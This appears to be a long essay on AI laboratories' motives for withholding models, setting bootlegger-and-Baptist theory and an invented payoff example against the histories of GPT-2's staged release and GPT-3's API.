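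Patents protect processes less well than products. In a 1994 survey of large American manufacturers, secrecy scored 51% for both, while patents scored 35% for products and 23% for processes. A patent on a process may disclose too much to competitors, who can often find a way around it. A recipe for training a model is a process, so a company has an ordinary commercial reason to keep even a harmless one secret. Secrecy can also cover unfinished work and records of failed training runs, and knowing about those failures could save a rival a lot of money.

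Competitors may legally rediscover what a company keeps secret or work it out from the product, and employees take knowledge with them when they leave. Hall and colleagues cite American court data in which the great majority of trade-secret cases involved accusations against former employees or business partners. For an AI laboratory, secrecy mainly delays rivals, and the length of the delay depends on how close they already are. Most of the surveys covered manufacturers and all of them are old, so they are only a rough guide to AI companies.

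Offering a model through an API lets a developer earn money from it while keeping the model itself secret. Shevlane notes that the developer can limit how many queries each user makes, which hinders anyone who wants to train a copy on the model's answers and may also slow down a spammer.

A reputation for care can also help a laboratory that acts alone, by attracting staff or cautious customers, but only if people can tell the careful laboratory from the others. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Similarly, Nash observes that firms can enjoy many of the collective benefits of trade associations with environmental codes without joining them. Careless competitors therefore get some of the benefit of a careful laboratory's restraint, while that laboratory alone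 bears the losses.

The largest gain may come later, if voluntary restraint affects the law, for example by preventing a new one. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models this as a game in three stages. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, consumers then decide whether to pay the cost of organising to demand a stricter rule, and finally the firms compete for sales. If organising is very expensive, consumers pose no threat and the firms make no voluntary cuts. If it is very cheap, the firms may be unable to satisfy consumers at an acceptable cost. In between, they can cut pollution just enough that consumers don't organise, and they can do so in more situations if they act together.

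The paper's evidence comes from American releases of 17 toxic chemicals that the government did not then regulate. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. This fits the idea that firms were responding to the threat of regulation. But in 1987 federal law also began to require public information about toxic releases, and firms may have wanted to avoid bad publicity even where they did not expect a new rule.

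*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested the idea more directly through experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. A laboratory that acts alone can therefore expect to reduce demand for strict regulation somewhat, but less than if its rivals joined in.

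Voluntary restraint can also lead to a law that binds rivals. DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs, refrigerant chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but its patents had expired and its profit margins were low. In 1988 it volunteered to stop making them by 1999. Lyon argues in *Regulation* that this showed officials that the switch was affordable. In 1990 governments tightened the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone, to phase out CFC production by 2000. DuPont, the bootlegger in this case, had a substantial lead in substitutes and gained more than any other firm. Lyon thinks the environmental benefits outweighed any loss of competition, so the result was probably good for everyone else too.

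A laboratory that withholds a model and stays in business likewise gives officials evidence that others could afford to do the same. But it also risks stricter treatment if voluntary action fails to prevent a law. In the theoretical model in Lyon and Maxwell's *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (2016), regulators may then demand more from the firms that had already done the most. Large laboratories have less to fear than small ones from a law that applies to everyone. Singla's *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (2023), a study of American regulations from 1970 to 2018, found that higher compliance costs reduced sales and profitability at small firms and raised both at large ones.

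### An invented laboratory

The following example is invented, but it shows how much an outsider can learn about a laboratory's motives from what it withholds. The laboratory has four options. Each has a profit in millions of dollars and a risk reduction, in arbitrary units, compared with releasing the weights. The laboratory chooses the option with the highest value of

profit + safety weight × risk reduction

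The safety weight is the amount, also in millions of dollars, that the laboratory would give up for one more unit of risk reduction. A laboratory that cares only about money has a safety weight of zero.

| Option | Profit | Risk reduction | Chosen when the safety weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 0 | 0 | Never |
| API, nothing disclosed | 80 | 7 | Below 10 |
| API, safety evaluations disclosed | 70 | 8 | Between 10 and 60 |
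| No release | −50 | 10 | Above 60 |

Opening the weights brings goodwill and attracts recruits but gives rivals a valuable design, so the laboratory only breaks even. Selling access through an API earns 80. Disclosing the safety evaluations costs 10, because they contain technical information and may put off customers. It also reduces risk by one more unit, because outsiders can prepare for the dangers, so the laboratory discloses them if its safety weight is above 10. Releasing nothing would cost another 120 and reduce risk by two more units, which is worthwhile only if the safety weight is above 60.

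The laboratory keeps its model weights closed however much importance it places on safety, even if it places none, so an outsider cannot infer its motives from closed weights alone. Disclosure and non-release do reveal something about its motives, because a laboratory that cared only about money would choose neither. They are costly signals, meaning acts that would be too expensive for someone who lacked the commitment.

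This inference works only if the act is expensive. If customers insist on seeing safety evaluations, a lab may profit from publishing them. Withholding a model may also cost little if the company lacks the computers to serve it or can earn as much by using it internally.

One can also read the example as an argument between two teams. The commercial team would choose the API with nothing disclosed, and the safety team would choose no release. Both prefer the API to open weights, so they form a coalition on that question, but they disagree about disclosure and about whether to release the model at all. The safety weight then measures the safety team's influence over the leadership. In this first version of the example, the safety team has no effect on whether the weights stay closed, because the commercial team would have kept them closed anyway.

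Suppose that rivals release good open models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* describes evidence from one marketplace that the shares of open and closed models change with their relative prices and capabilities, which suggests that they compete. The API's profit falls to 30 with nothing disclosed and 20 with the evaluations disclosed, while non-release still loses 50. Opening the weights now earns 40, because the laboratory has less of an advantage to give away. It can still hope for the benefits listed in the *International AI Safety Report*: developers of open-weight models often see their frameworks become industry standards and can recruit from the people who use them.

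The laboratory now opens its model weights if its safety weight is below about 1.4, since the API earns 10 less than opening them and reduces risk by 7 units. It chooses the API with nothing disclosed between 1.4 and 10, discloses its evaluations between 10 and 35, and releases nothing above 35. The threshold for releasing nothing has fallen from 60 because the laboratory has less API revenue to give up. The safety team now affects whether the model weights are opened, because a laboratory with no concern for safety would open them.

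These calculations hold the risk reductions fixed to isolate the effect of profit. In practice, the rivals' open models would also make withholding less effective at reducing risk. If every risk reduction were half as large, each threshold would double, and the laboratory would open its weights at any safety weight below about 2.9, possibly without caring any less about safety.

### Five predictions

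Salop and colleagues suggest ruling out rent-seeking when a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring in profit, although this would not prove that the rule served the public. The useful predictions for AI laboratories concern decisions where the profit and public-interest motives conflict, as with Yandle's claim about the details of rules.

1. Restraint will mostly take profitable forms. Companies should often sell access through an API and leave out technical details, but they should rarely keep a finished model off the market for long. In the example, only a laboratory with a safety weight above 60 gives up its sales. Repeated, expensive decisions not to release would count against this prediction. Widespread use of APIs would be weak evidence for it, because a laboratory that cares a good deal about safety may choose an API too.

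2. The scope of withholding will grow from risky information to valuable information. Once employees and the public accept safety as a reason for secrecy, a company can use the same reason for details that would help competitors much more than criminals, such as how to train a model cheaply. A company guided only by safety would withhold dangerous information even when it had no commercial value, and publish harmless information even when competitors wanted it. Growing secrecy alone would not confirm the prediction, since trade secrecy explains that without any Baptists. The company must also be using safety to justify it.

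3. Safety disclosures will shrink when they cost money. If disclosing the evaluations in the first version of the example cost 30 instead of 10, the laboratory would need a safety weight above 30 to disclose them. A laboratory with a safety weight of 20 would stop, even though its concern about safety had not changed. The prediction would fail if companies went on publishing equally detailed findings after those findings began to help competitors or drive away customers. An outsider would also need to check that the missing details were not themselves dangerous.

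4. Restraint will end when the rent does. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) reaches a similar result without any concern for safety. In its two-period model, a developer that opens its model too far loses the second period to a competitor, so one that hopes to stay ahead limits its openness. One that expects to lose anyway opens up as much as it can and takes its profit in the first period, which the paper calls a "harvest" strategy. The difficulty is that open rivals reduce the safety benefit of withholding at the same time as the profit. A clear test needs a case where only one of them changed, for example a model that remained unusually dangerous after rivals had destroyed its commercial advantage.

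5. Companies will prefer laws that fit what they already do. In the earlier calculation, the careful laboratory gained from a rule that cost it 1 cent and its rivals 10 cents. A company that sells through an API should therefore support rules on security and testing that it already follows, and be less keen on rules that would make it change. It should also care about exact definitions. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) represents openness as a number between 0 and 1, with a regulatory threshold above which a model counts as open, and a small change in such a threshold could decide which companies have to change their practice. Sincere belief would produce some of the same lobbying, since a company that thinks its precautions are right will recommend them to others. The prediction would be wrong if companies regularly campaigned for rules that cost them more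 than their competitors.

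## Who wanted GPT-2 withheld in 2019, and why

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and, in the same blog post, declined to release the full model. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could continue almost any opening a user typed. Given two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it wrote a news story quoting a plausible biologist from the University of La Paz.

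OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use models like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce abusive posts and spam in bulk. The company gave a Baptist's reason from the start. It is harder to tell whether anyone also wanted GPT-2 withheld for profit, because OpenAI had no product to protect but was about to start looking for investors.

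### The decision inside OpenAI

Some of OpenAI's staff were thinking about when to withhold research before they finished GPT-2. In 2018 several of them helped write *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that discussed whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing for security reasons, or not publish at all. One co-author later told Shevlane that it was easier to talk about publication norms than to do something about them.

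Shevlane's dissertation reconstructs the decision from interviews, chiefly with a senior member of OpenAI whom he calls Cameron. Staff tried out GPT-2 during 2018, when it was still in development, and asked colleagues whether they should worry about "deep fakes for text". Most people weren't sure. Some told Cameron not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Another interviewee mentioned the political background, including misinformation on Facebook.

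The model improved as training continued. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used it in an airport to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted samples on Slack and told colleagues how many attempts each had taken, so nobody would think he had picked the best ones. He recalls that this alarmed people much more.

Fear of misuse was only part of the reason for withholding GPT-2. Cameron said that it was also "a symbolic thing", and a member of the policy team, whom Shevlane calls Robin, agreed that there was some symbolism. They expected fast progress, and Cameron thought that laboratories would not be ready in five years, when it would matter, unless they started changing their publication habits while caution still looked like a joke. This explains how OpenAI could withhold the model while admitting it was unsure the decision was right.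 The reason is still a Baptist's, although the danger it addresses comes from later models.

The last push to announce GPT-2 came from Google, whose researchers published a blog post in January 2019 about a related design, Transformer-XL. The post listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the design's exciting applications. Cameron and others concluded that Google was working on the same thing and would not try an unusual release policy, and they wanted to speak first and frame the discussion. This motive is difficult to classify, because a laboratory would have had reason to hurry whether it wanted attention or was worried about safety. If a similar model had already been available, withholding GPT-2 would have prevented nothing and set no precedent.

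Shevlane's account mentions no product manager or investor asking for GPT-2 to stay closed. This is some evidence against a commercial motive, but the people Shevlane quotes on the decision include the policy staff who argued for it. They were also speaking after critics had accused them of staging a stunt, which gave them a reason to remember their better motives.

### Four releases in nine months

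OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, or weights. It first reported the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and later as 124, 355 and 774 million. The table uses the later figures.

| Date in 2019 | What anyone could download | What OpenAI kept back |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Technical paper, 124-million model, code for generating text | The three larger models, the training code, the dataset |
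| May | 355-million model, sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text | The two largest models, except from approved partners |
| 20 August | 774-million model, a standard agreement for sharing models | The largest model, except from approved partners |
| 5 November | The full model of 1.5 billion parameters, a tool for detecting its output | None of the four models |

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May and reviewed how the release had gone in its final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Four outside groups studied the larger models while OpenAI withheld them. Cornell University looked at whether GPT-2 could fool readers, the Middlebury Institute at how extremists might use it, the University of Oregon at its biases, and the University of Texas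 at Austin at how easily software could detect its writing.

Their results gave OpenAI some reason to worry. In one group of Cornell's readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the better samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI also estimated in August that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, while its own research suggested that existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s. In the post releasing the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI wrote that the credibility findings made it more cautious about releasing language models.

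According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), OpenAI wrote in its six-month report that careful monitoring had found no attempts at malicious use, but several helpful uses, such as completing code and correcting grammar. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. The Middlebury researchers had meanwhile shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

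This record is weak evidence about whether the full model was dangerous. Until August the public had only the two smallest versions, and OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. A lack of misuse also would not show that the original fear was insincere, since nobody had that evidence in February.

The reasoning behind the last step is more questionable. Cornell's readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI said that the small increase over the 774-million model made it more inclined to release. Comparing a new model with what people already have is sensible, but OpenAI had itself released the smaller model it used for comparison. A developer that always compares its next model with its last one could release something quite dangerous through a series of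 small steps.

### Money and publicity

A month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money. It said it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing and hiring talented people. It called the new structure "capped-profit" because investors and employees could earn a return only up to a limit. For early investors the limit was 100 times their stake, and TechCrunch remarked that some people thought the structure was "limited" in name only.

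Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) contrasted the deal with OpenAI's original aim of working without any need to make money. In October, Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised (Fortune, 2019).

The reorganisation also affected the Baptists. Irpan (2020) notes in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* that the language, safety and policy teams all ended up on the for-profit side. The staff who had argued for withholding GPT-2 were soon working for a company whose employees could share in its profits. The two announcements came so close together that planning for the company probably overlapped with the debate about GPT-2. But Shevlane's interviews trace the policy team's interest in publication norms back to 2018, so the new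 company cannot have created it.

Critics in 2019 mostly suspected OpenAI of wanting publicity. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who studied language models had reacted largely with hostility. Many claimed GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret only to generate hype. The company had let a few journalists use the full model before other researchers could, which led to headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse". OpenAI's post also ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

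Shevlane gives a good reason why this charge was hard to dispel: a laboratory that calls its model dangerously new is also claiming credit for achieving something new. Researchers already resented corporate laboratories for marketing their papers better than universities could. One mocked the announcement by saying "So it's dangerous now" after pointing out that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points.

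Publicity is an unusual kind of profit for a bootlegger because it does not depend on rivals being denied the product. OpenAI could also have publicised an open model, but secrecy probably added to the attention. Connor Leahy, a German student who tried to copy GPT-2, told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned it into a myth, "something magical, something scary".

Several facts count against an ordinary commercial motive. OpenAI sold nothing in 2019, and its first commercial product, the GPT-3 API, came a year later. It published a paper describing how it had built GPT-2, which a company protecting a trade secret would not have done, and it said openly that other researchers could reproduce the results. In November, four months after Microsoft invested, OpenAI released the full model for free, so Microsoft gained no lasting exclusive access to GPT-2.

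These facts don't rule out the publicity motive. OpenAI had already gotten the attention in February, and releasing the model later did not undo that. By November other groups had released models of similar size, so OpenAI had little left to protect. The angry reaction is somewhat better evidence against a publicity motive, because OpenAI needed to recruit from the community it offended. Cameron said the team had expected a bad reception and "weren't naive" about it. But an announcement that annoyed researchers may still have impressed investors.

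OpenAI could therefore expect some commercial benefit from withholding GPT-2. But there is no evidence that anyone pushed to withhold it for that reason, or that the company would have released the model if there had been no such benefit.

### Objections on public-interest grounds

Many critics opposed the decision without doubting OpenAI's motives. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, did not say whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but objected to how it did so. It argued that OpenAI had published a list of possible harms instead of a proper risk assessment, and that by refusing academics access, it had stopped them from checking the list or looking for remedies.

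EFF also rejected the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. In that field, researchers keep a flaw secret until the software's maker repairs it. EFF argued that nobody could repair society's vulnerability to fake news in the same way, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing. EFF said that waiting would only increase the risk as powerful institutions built their own versions.

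Howard was less sure. He estimated that renting the processors to train GPT-2 in a month would cost about $50,000, and perhaps twice that with trial and error. Copying it would probably take other organisations at least a couple of months, which would give people time to prepare. But the user he feared most was a foreign government trying to influence an election, which could easily afford $100,000, while the small groups that might build defences could not. He accepted that releasing the model would bring misuse sooner, but thought withholding it would leave people less able to respond, and he reached no conclusion about which was better.

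OpenAI had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media was easier to produce than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth. OpenAI answered its critics partly by adopting staged release and outside partnerships in May. These steps gave critics a clearer path to publication and gave some researchers access to the larger models. But the partnerships were narrow. OpenAI had to approve each project, and most researchers had to wait for the public releases.

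Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, gave a more general reply in August. He told MIT Technology Review that anyone hoping to handle much more powerful AI well would need many historical examples, and that OpenAI was creating one. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, had also suggested that staged release might be useful as a precedent, though she thought it achieved little for GPT-2, which was too easy to copy. If OpenAI mainly wanted to practise, its warning about GPT-2 itself was stronger than it needed to be. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, made roughly this complaint when he praised the gradual release but questioned "all the fanfare".

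EFF came closest to Yandle's argument. It pointed out that private companies already had reasons to withhold code and data that might contain proprietary information, and that an open research culture pushed them to publish anyway. If a respected laboratory broke with that culture, others might start to think secrecy acceptable. In Yandle's terms, sincere Baptists could help bootleggers elsewhere justify secrecy, whether or not OpenAI was a bootlegger itself.

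### The copies and who paid for them

The first serious test of staged release came in late May, when researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 that they had designed to write fake news. The project took them about two months. Readers rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda, but the researchers had also used Grover to build a detector for such text.

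Rowan Zellers's group at first kept the largest Grover models off the internet, but they published the training code and sent the models to researchers who asked by email. Zellers, the lead author, vetted these researchers by doing little more than searching online for their names. He told Shevlane that not releasing such models was "the biggest danger", because nobody could then study defences. The group had decided to build Grover partly because of OpenAI's restrictions. When they applied to study GPT-2, OpenAI offered only a demonstration version of one of the smaller withheld models.

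In June Leahy announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of corporate greed. Clark called him and described how propagandists might use the model, which made Leahy hesitate but did not persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, then told him that GPT-2 would probably do little harm, but that laboratories needed a norm of taking their time so that nobody would feel rushed when a model really was dangerous. Leahy immediately agreed and kept his model private. The model later proved much weaker than he had thought, so withholding it prevented little harm, but his decision shows that the argument for a norm could persuade someone who had at first suspected OpenAI's motives.

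Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, went ahead and published a model of 1.5 billion parameters in August. It performed slightly worse than the full GPT-2 on most tests. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer towards a chosen topic or style, including the style of an online conspiracy-theory forum.

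Salesforce made moral arguments when it released its model. Its researchers wrote that scientists could not be relied on to restrain themselves, and that they had sought a review from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members from companies and civil society, to bring in values from across society. A member of the Partnership's staff described a more limited process to Shevlane. Salesforce had received a list of questions and answered them privately, the Partnership's member organisations had played no part, and its staff had not recommended release. When Shevlane asked to see Salesforce's answers, he learned that they were confidential.

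Other groups followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face, a start-up that strongly supported open-source AI, said in May that it would not publish a larger version before OpenAI did. One employee explained that publishing first would have been unfair, since the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2. AI21, an Israeli company, believed that OpenAI exaggerated the danger but held back its larger model out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue. Shevlane calls the result a partial success. He estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could download something comparable to the full GPT-2.

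The delay might have been longer without free computing from Google. Leahy borrowed specialised chips, called TPUs, through a Google programme for researchers. He had almost given up because they had too little memory, but Google offered him a much larger system after he mentioned in a feedback email that he was trying to build GPT-2. He valued the computing at around $43,000. Gokaslan and Cohen used about $500,000 worth, though Gokaslan said that they wasted most of it and that a patient person could train such a model for under $10,000. The Grover and CTRL researchers also thanked Google for help with computing.

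Gokaslan thought Google was so generous because the more researchers published models that ran on TPUs, the more companies would want to build on that work and have to rent TPUs from Google. For a while, large models of this type were much easier to train on TPUs than on anything else. He also recalled that Google's team asked him and Cohen to publish quietly, because it did not want headlines about giving away dangerous computing power.

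Nvidia sold rival chips and had a similar interest. It trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code, which made such models easier to train on its hardware. It kept the weights private, and Cameron believed it did so to avoid bad publicity. Robin pointed out to Shevlane that a chip company gains when many people train large models but gains much less from giving away a finished one.

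The clearest alliance of moral and commercial interests in 2019 was therefore on the side of release. Zellers and Cohen argued that openness would help people defend themselves against fake text, and Google supplied computing time because it expected to gain customers. This resembles the subsidy in Shogren's model, in which bootleggers pay Baptists, although Google presumably cared about selling computing time rather than defeating OpenAI's policy. Google also helped the Grover team, which initially withheld its largest models, so its support can't have depended on a promise to publish. The account of Google's motives comes from one of the students who benefited, but it fits Google's interest in renting out computers.

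### How far GPT-2 fits the model

The Baptists who favored withholding GPT-2 were OpenAI's policy researchers. They had wanted to try a new way of publishing since 2018, and GPT-2 was their opportunity. Their reasons match what the company said in public. A bootlegger is much harder to identify. OpenAI as a whole stood to gain from looking important shortly before it sought billions of dollars, so it qualifies if a bootlegger is anyone who benefits from a restriction. But Yandle's model explains a decision only if the bootlegger's support influenced it, and the evidence for that is weak.

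The Baptists could probably have won without bootleggers because OpenAI had no sales to lose by withholding GPT-2. Almost any concern about safety would have been enough for OpenAI to withhold it, just as a very small safety weight is enough in the invented laboratory. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how much revenue OpenAI would have given up for safety at the time.

The restriction also ended quickly, as Yandle would expect when only Baptists supported it. Solaiman, who worked on the release at OpenAI, notes that some people still recommend staged release, so the restriction was short partly by design. OpenAI said it kept to its original schedule in November to provide a complete test case, even though others had already released larger models. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the copies had also contributed to the decision. By then, withholding GPT-2 would have done little for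 safety, and OpenAI had no revenue that depended on keeping it closed.

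## What was withheld once there was a product to sell

In early 2020, about two months after the full GPT-2 was released, OpenAI researchers set up an internal tool that let colleagues try its newest language model. Cameron, the senior staff member who had told Shevlane about GPT-2, did not think the tool began as a commercial project. Staff learned more about a large model the more they played with it.

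The new model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI had trained it on about 50 times as much text. Users could set it a new task by typing a few examples. For instance, they could type an English word with its French equivalent, then "cheese", to prompt it for "fromage".

Staff soon realised that GPT-3 "might be good enough to be like a product", as Cameron put it. He mentioned the 2019 agreement with Microsoft, "a slight incentive to try and make some money", and the value of showing Microsoft that OpenAI could make money. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. In June it announced the API but did not release the weights.

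With GPT-3, OpenAI could lose sales by giving the model away, which had not been true of GPT-2. GPT-3 is therefore a better test of the prediction that labs will mostly choose forms of restraint that are profitable.

### Why an API suited both groups

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of releasing the models. Sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The models were so large that few companies could afford to run them, so an API would make them available to smaller businesses. And OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing who had access. Years later, OpenAI quoted its points about revenue and misuse in a comment to an American government agency.

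The point about size is sound. Leahy, who had copied GPT-2 as a student, told Shevlane that even someone with a free copy of GPT-3 would need hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to run it. But the model's size is only a reason to offer an API, and OpenAI could have offered one and released the weights too. Only revenue and misuse explain why it withheld them, and OpenAI listed revenue first. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out the contrast with GPT-2.

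A company that charges for each query to its model has to know who sent it and be able to turn people away. It needs the same powers to police misuse, such as propaganda. By default, OpenAI also showed users only the five most likely next words and their probabilities, presumably because fuller results would have helped someone train a copy. That would have cost OpenAI sales, and nobody would have been monitoring the people who used the copy.

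Shevlane calls this kind of arrangement structured access. Laboratories that print DNA do something similar when they screen customers' orders. Structured access combines two kinds of control. Use controls limit who may use the model and for what, for example by refusing a customer who wants it for medical diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping those limits by changing the model or making their own.

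Controls on copying protect a commercial team's revenue whatever customers do with the model, but a use control costs it money every time OpenAI turns a customer away. The invented laboratory had reason to keep its weights closed even if it cared nothing for safety. OpenAI likewise revealed little about its motives by preventing copies, and its use controls are better evidence of them.

OpenAI did restrict what its customers could build. Its staff reviewed each application before launch, and its guidelines banned political uses, adult content and automated posts on social media. It built software to recognise political text, partly to spot election propaganda. In April 2021 OpenAI found through its monitoring that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. It asked the game's makers to add a filter, and players complained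 that the filter blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop".

These measures took staff time and annoyed paying customers. They may also have protected the company from a scandal, so they do not prove that OpenAI would have given up much money for safety. But a company that only wanted to look cautious could have done less. Robin, the policy researcher from the GPT-2 interviews, said that as far as he knew, few companies with APIs supervised their customers so closely.

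The monitoring also missed things. In the summer of 2020 a Berkeley student named Liam Porr borrowed someone else's access and had GPT-3 write roughly one self-help blog post a day. One post reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum, whose readers did not know a machine had written it. Porr stopped after two weeks because he had made his point. OpenAI had not intervened, and Porr told Shevlane that nothing in the text itself would have shown the company that anything was wrong.

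OpenAI's rule against open-ended applications is more suspicious, because it may have kept potential competitors away from what became the company's most famous product. Outside developers could probably have built a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions, but OpenAI did not want them to build one that would talk about anything. It launched such a chatbot itself, ChatGPT, in November 2022. However, OpenAI also had a straightforward safety reason for the rule, since an application that passed any request on to GPT-3 would have let users get around the other limits. Any commercial benefit was unintended if the company had no chatbot in mind when it wrote the rule.

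In September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products and services, while other customers continued to use the API (OpenAI, 2020). The deal was not necessarily careless, since one large company is easier to hold responsible than thousands of small ones. It was also the deal one would expect OpenAI to make with a major investor.

### A dull paper and a popular product

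The researchers who built GPT-3 wanted less attention for it than the people selling it did. Some of them feared that somebody would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system with abilities as wide-ranging as a person's, before anyone knew how to make it safe. They worried that an exciting paper might make this happen sooner.

Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper for this reason, but only by months, which he thought did not really count. Even that delay was nerve-racking, because another laboratory might publish first. The researchers also tried to write "a really big, dull paper". They filled it with graphs, discussed the model's weaknesses at length, and did not feature examples of its writing prominently. OpenAI published no blog post about the paper, although it had introduced GPT-2 with one.

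The product needed publicity to succeed. In July, early customers began showing online that GPT-3 could write working software, and worldwide searches for the model peaked nearly two months after the paper came out. It became one of the most hyped AI systems ever made. The researchers' precautions had required little sacrifice from OpenAI, and selling the model undid much of their effect. This fits the prediction about profitable restraint, although the researchers may have underestimated how much interest customers would create.

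Some people outside OpenAI thought it had withheld the wrong thing. Leahy told Shevlane that "99.9% of the damage" happened the moment the GPT-3 paper appeared, and he called its publication potentially "one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever". He said most researchers had regarded making models bigger as a silly way to make progress, which had usefully slowed the field. GPT-3 showed that it worked. Leahy compared this to the atomic bomb, whose only real secret was supposedly that someone could build it. Related papers by OpenAI set out "scaling laws", which describe how much a model improves as its developers add parameters, data and computing power.

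If Leahy was right, the paper OpenAI published was more dangerous than the weights it withheld. Yandle's model readily explains this, since the weights were what OpenAI could sell, while the paper brought it prestige and showed customers what the product could do. The authors also wanted credit for their work, and Robin mentioned that they had a career interest in publishing, which gave them a reason to favour release whatever the sales team thought.

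Shevlane thinks instead that laboratories govern what they can. He compares the problem to the old joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. With an API, OpenAI could watch how people used GPT-3, change the rules and withdraw access, but it had no influence over what readers did with an idea. It was also hard to know in advance whether a paper would do harm. Robin recalled that when OpenAI discussed this, there were plausible abstract arguments on both sides and no good way to choose between them.

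Part of Shevlane's point is that OpenAI had an option between releasing the model and withholding it, which kept most of the benefits of release and avoided some of the harm. It had no such option for the paper's central idea, since readers would learn from a single sentence that scaling worked. This difference remains even though a lab can easily control a paper by not publishing it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, decided in 2018 to publish less of its work, largely because it did not want to accidentally help others make AI more capable. Under both explanations, OpenAI would have published the paper and kept the weights closed in 2020, so the GPT-3 case does not show which is right.

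In late 2020 several safety researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. As of Shevlane's 2022 account, they had not publicly criticised OpenAI, but many onlookers had inferred that they left because the company's commercial incentives conflicted with reducing risk. These onlookers usually gave the GPT-3 API as their example. If they were right, the Baptists in this case left because their aims conflicted with those of the bootleggers.

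The inference is reasonable but weak. Dario Amodei, who became Anthropic's chief executive, was the last author listed on the GPT-3 paper, and Anthropic later sold access to its own models, so the group is unlikely to have objected to large models or APIs in principle. They may have disliked how OpenAI was handling them, or left for reasons that had little to do with GPT-3.

### The cost of making a copy

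OpenAI's control over GPT-2 lasted four to seven months. By February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, nobody had released an open model of the same size. Secrecy about the method cannot explain the difference, because OpenAI had published a paper on how GPT-3 worked and the design was similar to GPT-2's. But training GPT-3 had taken over 100 times as much computing power as training GPT-2. Robin described such models as "compressed compute", meaning that what a copier lacked was mostly the money and machines to train one.

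Leahy tried again anyway, this time to copy GPT-3. He had kept his GPT-2 copy private, but he wanted this one to be open so that researchers with little money could study how it worked before more dangerous versions arrived. He was a leading member of EleutherAI, which he called a "loose research collective". GPT-2 could usually fit on a single graphics processor, but a model the size of GPT-3 had to run across many machines. That took skilled engineering, though Leahy thought five to ten good engineers could manage it.

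Computing power was a bigger problem. Google's free programme, which had supplied the chips for the GPT-2 copies, could not provide enough. By December 2020 EleutherAI was ready to give up on a full-sized model. Then CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner that was moving into cloud computing, offered a deal in which EleutherAI would find out what hardware such models needed, CoreWeave would buy it, and EleutherAI could train a model and give it away. A global chip shortage delayed the order. EleutherAI released a model with 6 billion parameters in 2021 and one about a ninth of GPT-3's size, with 20 billion, in February 2022.

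Jack Clark, by then OpenAI's former policy director, criticised Google in March 2021 for supporting the project. He thought Google was helping to release models with real ethical problems without having to say whether it approved. As with GPT-2, hardware suppliers had a commercial reason to support openness.

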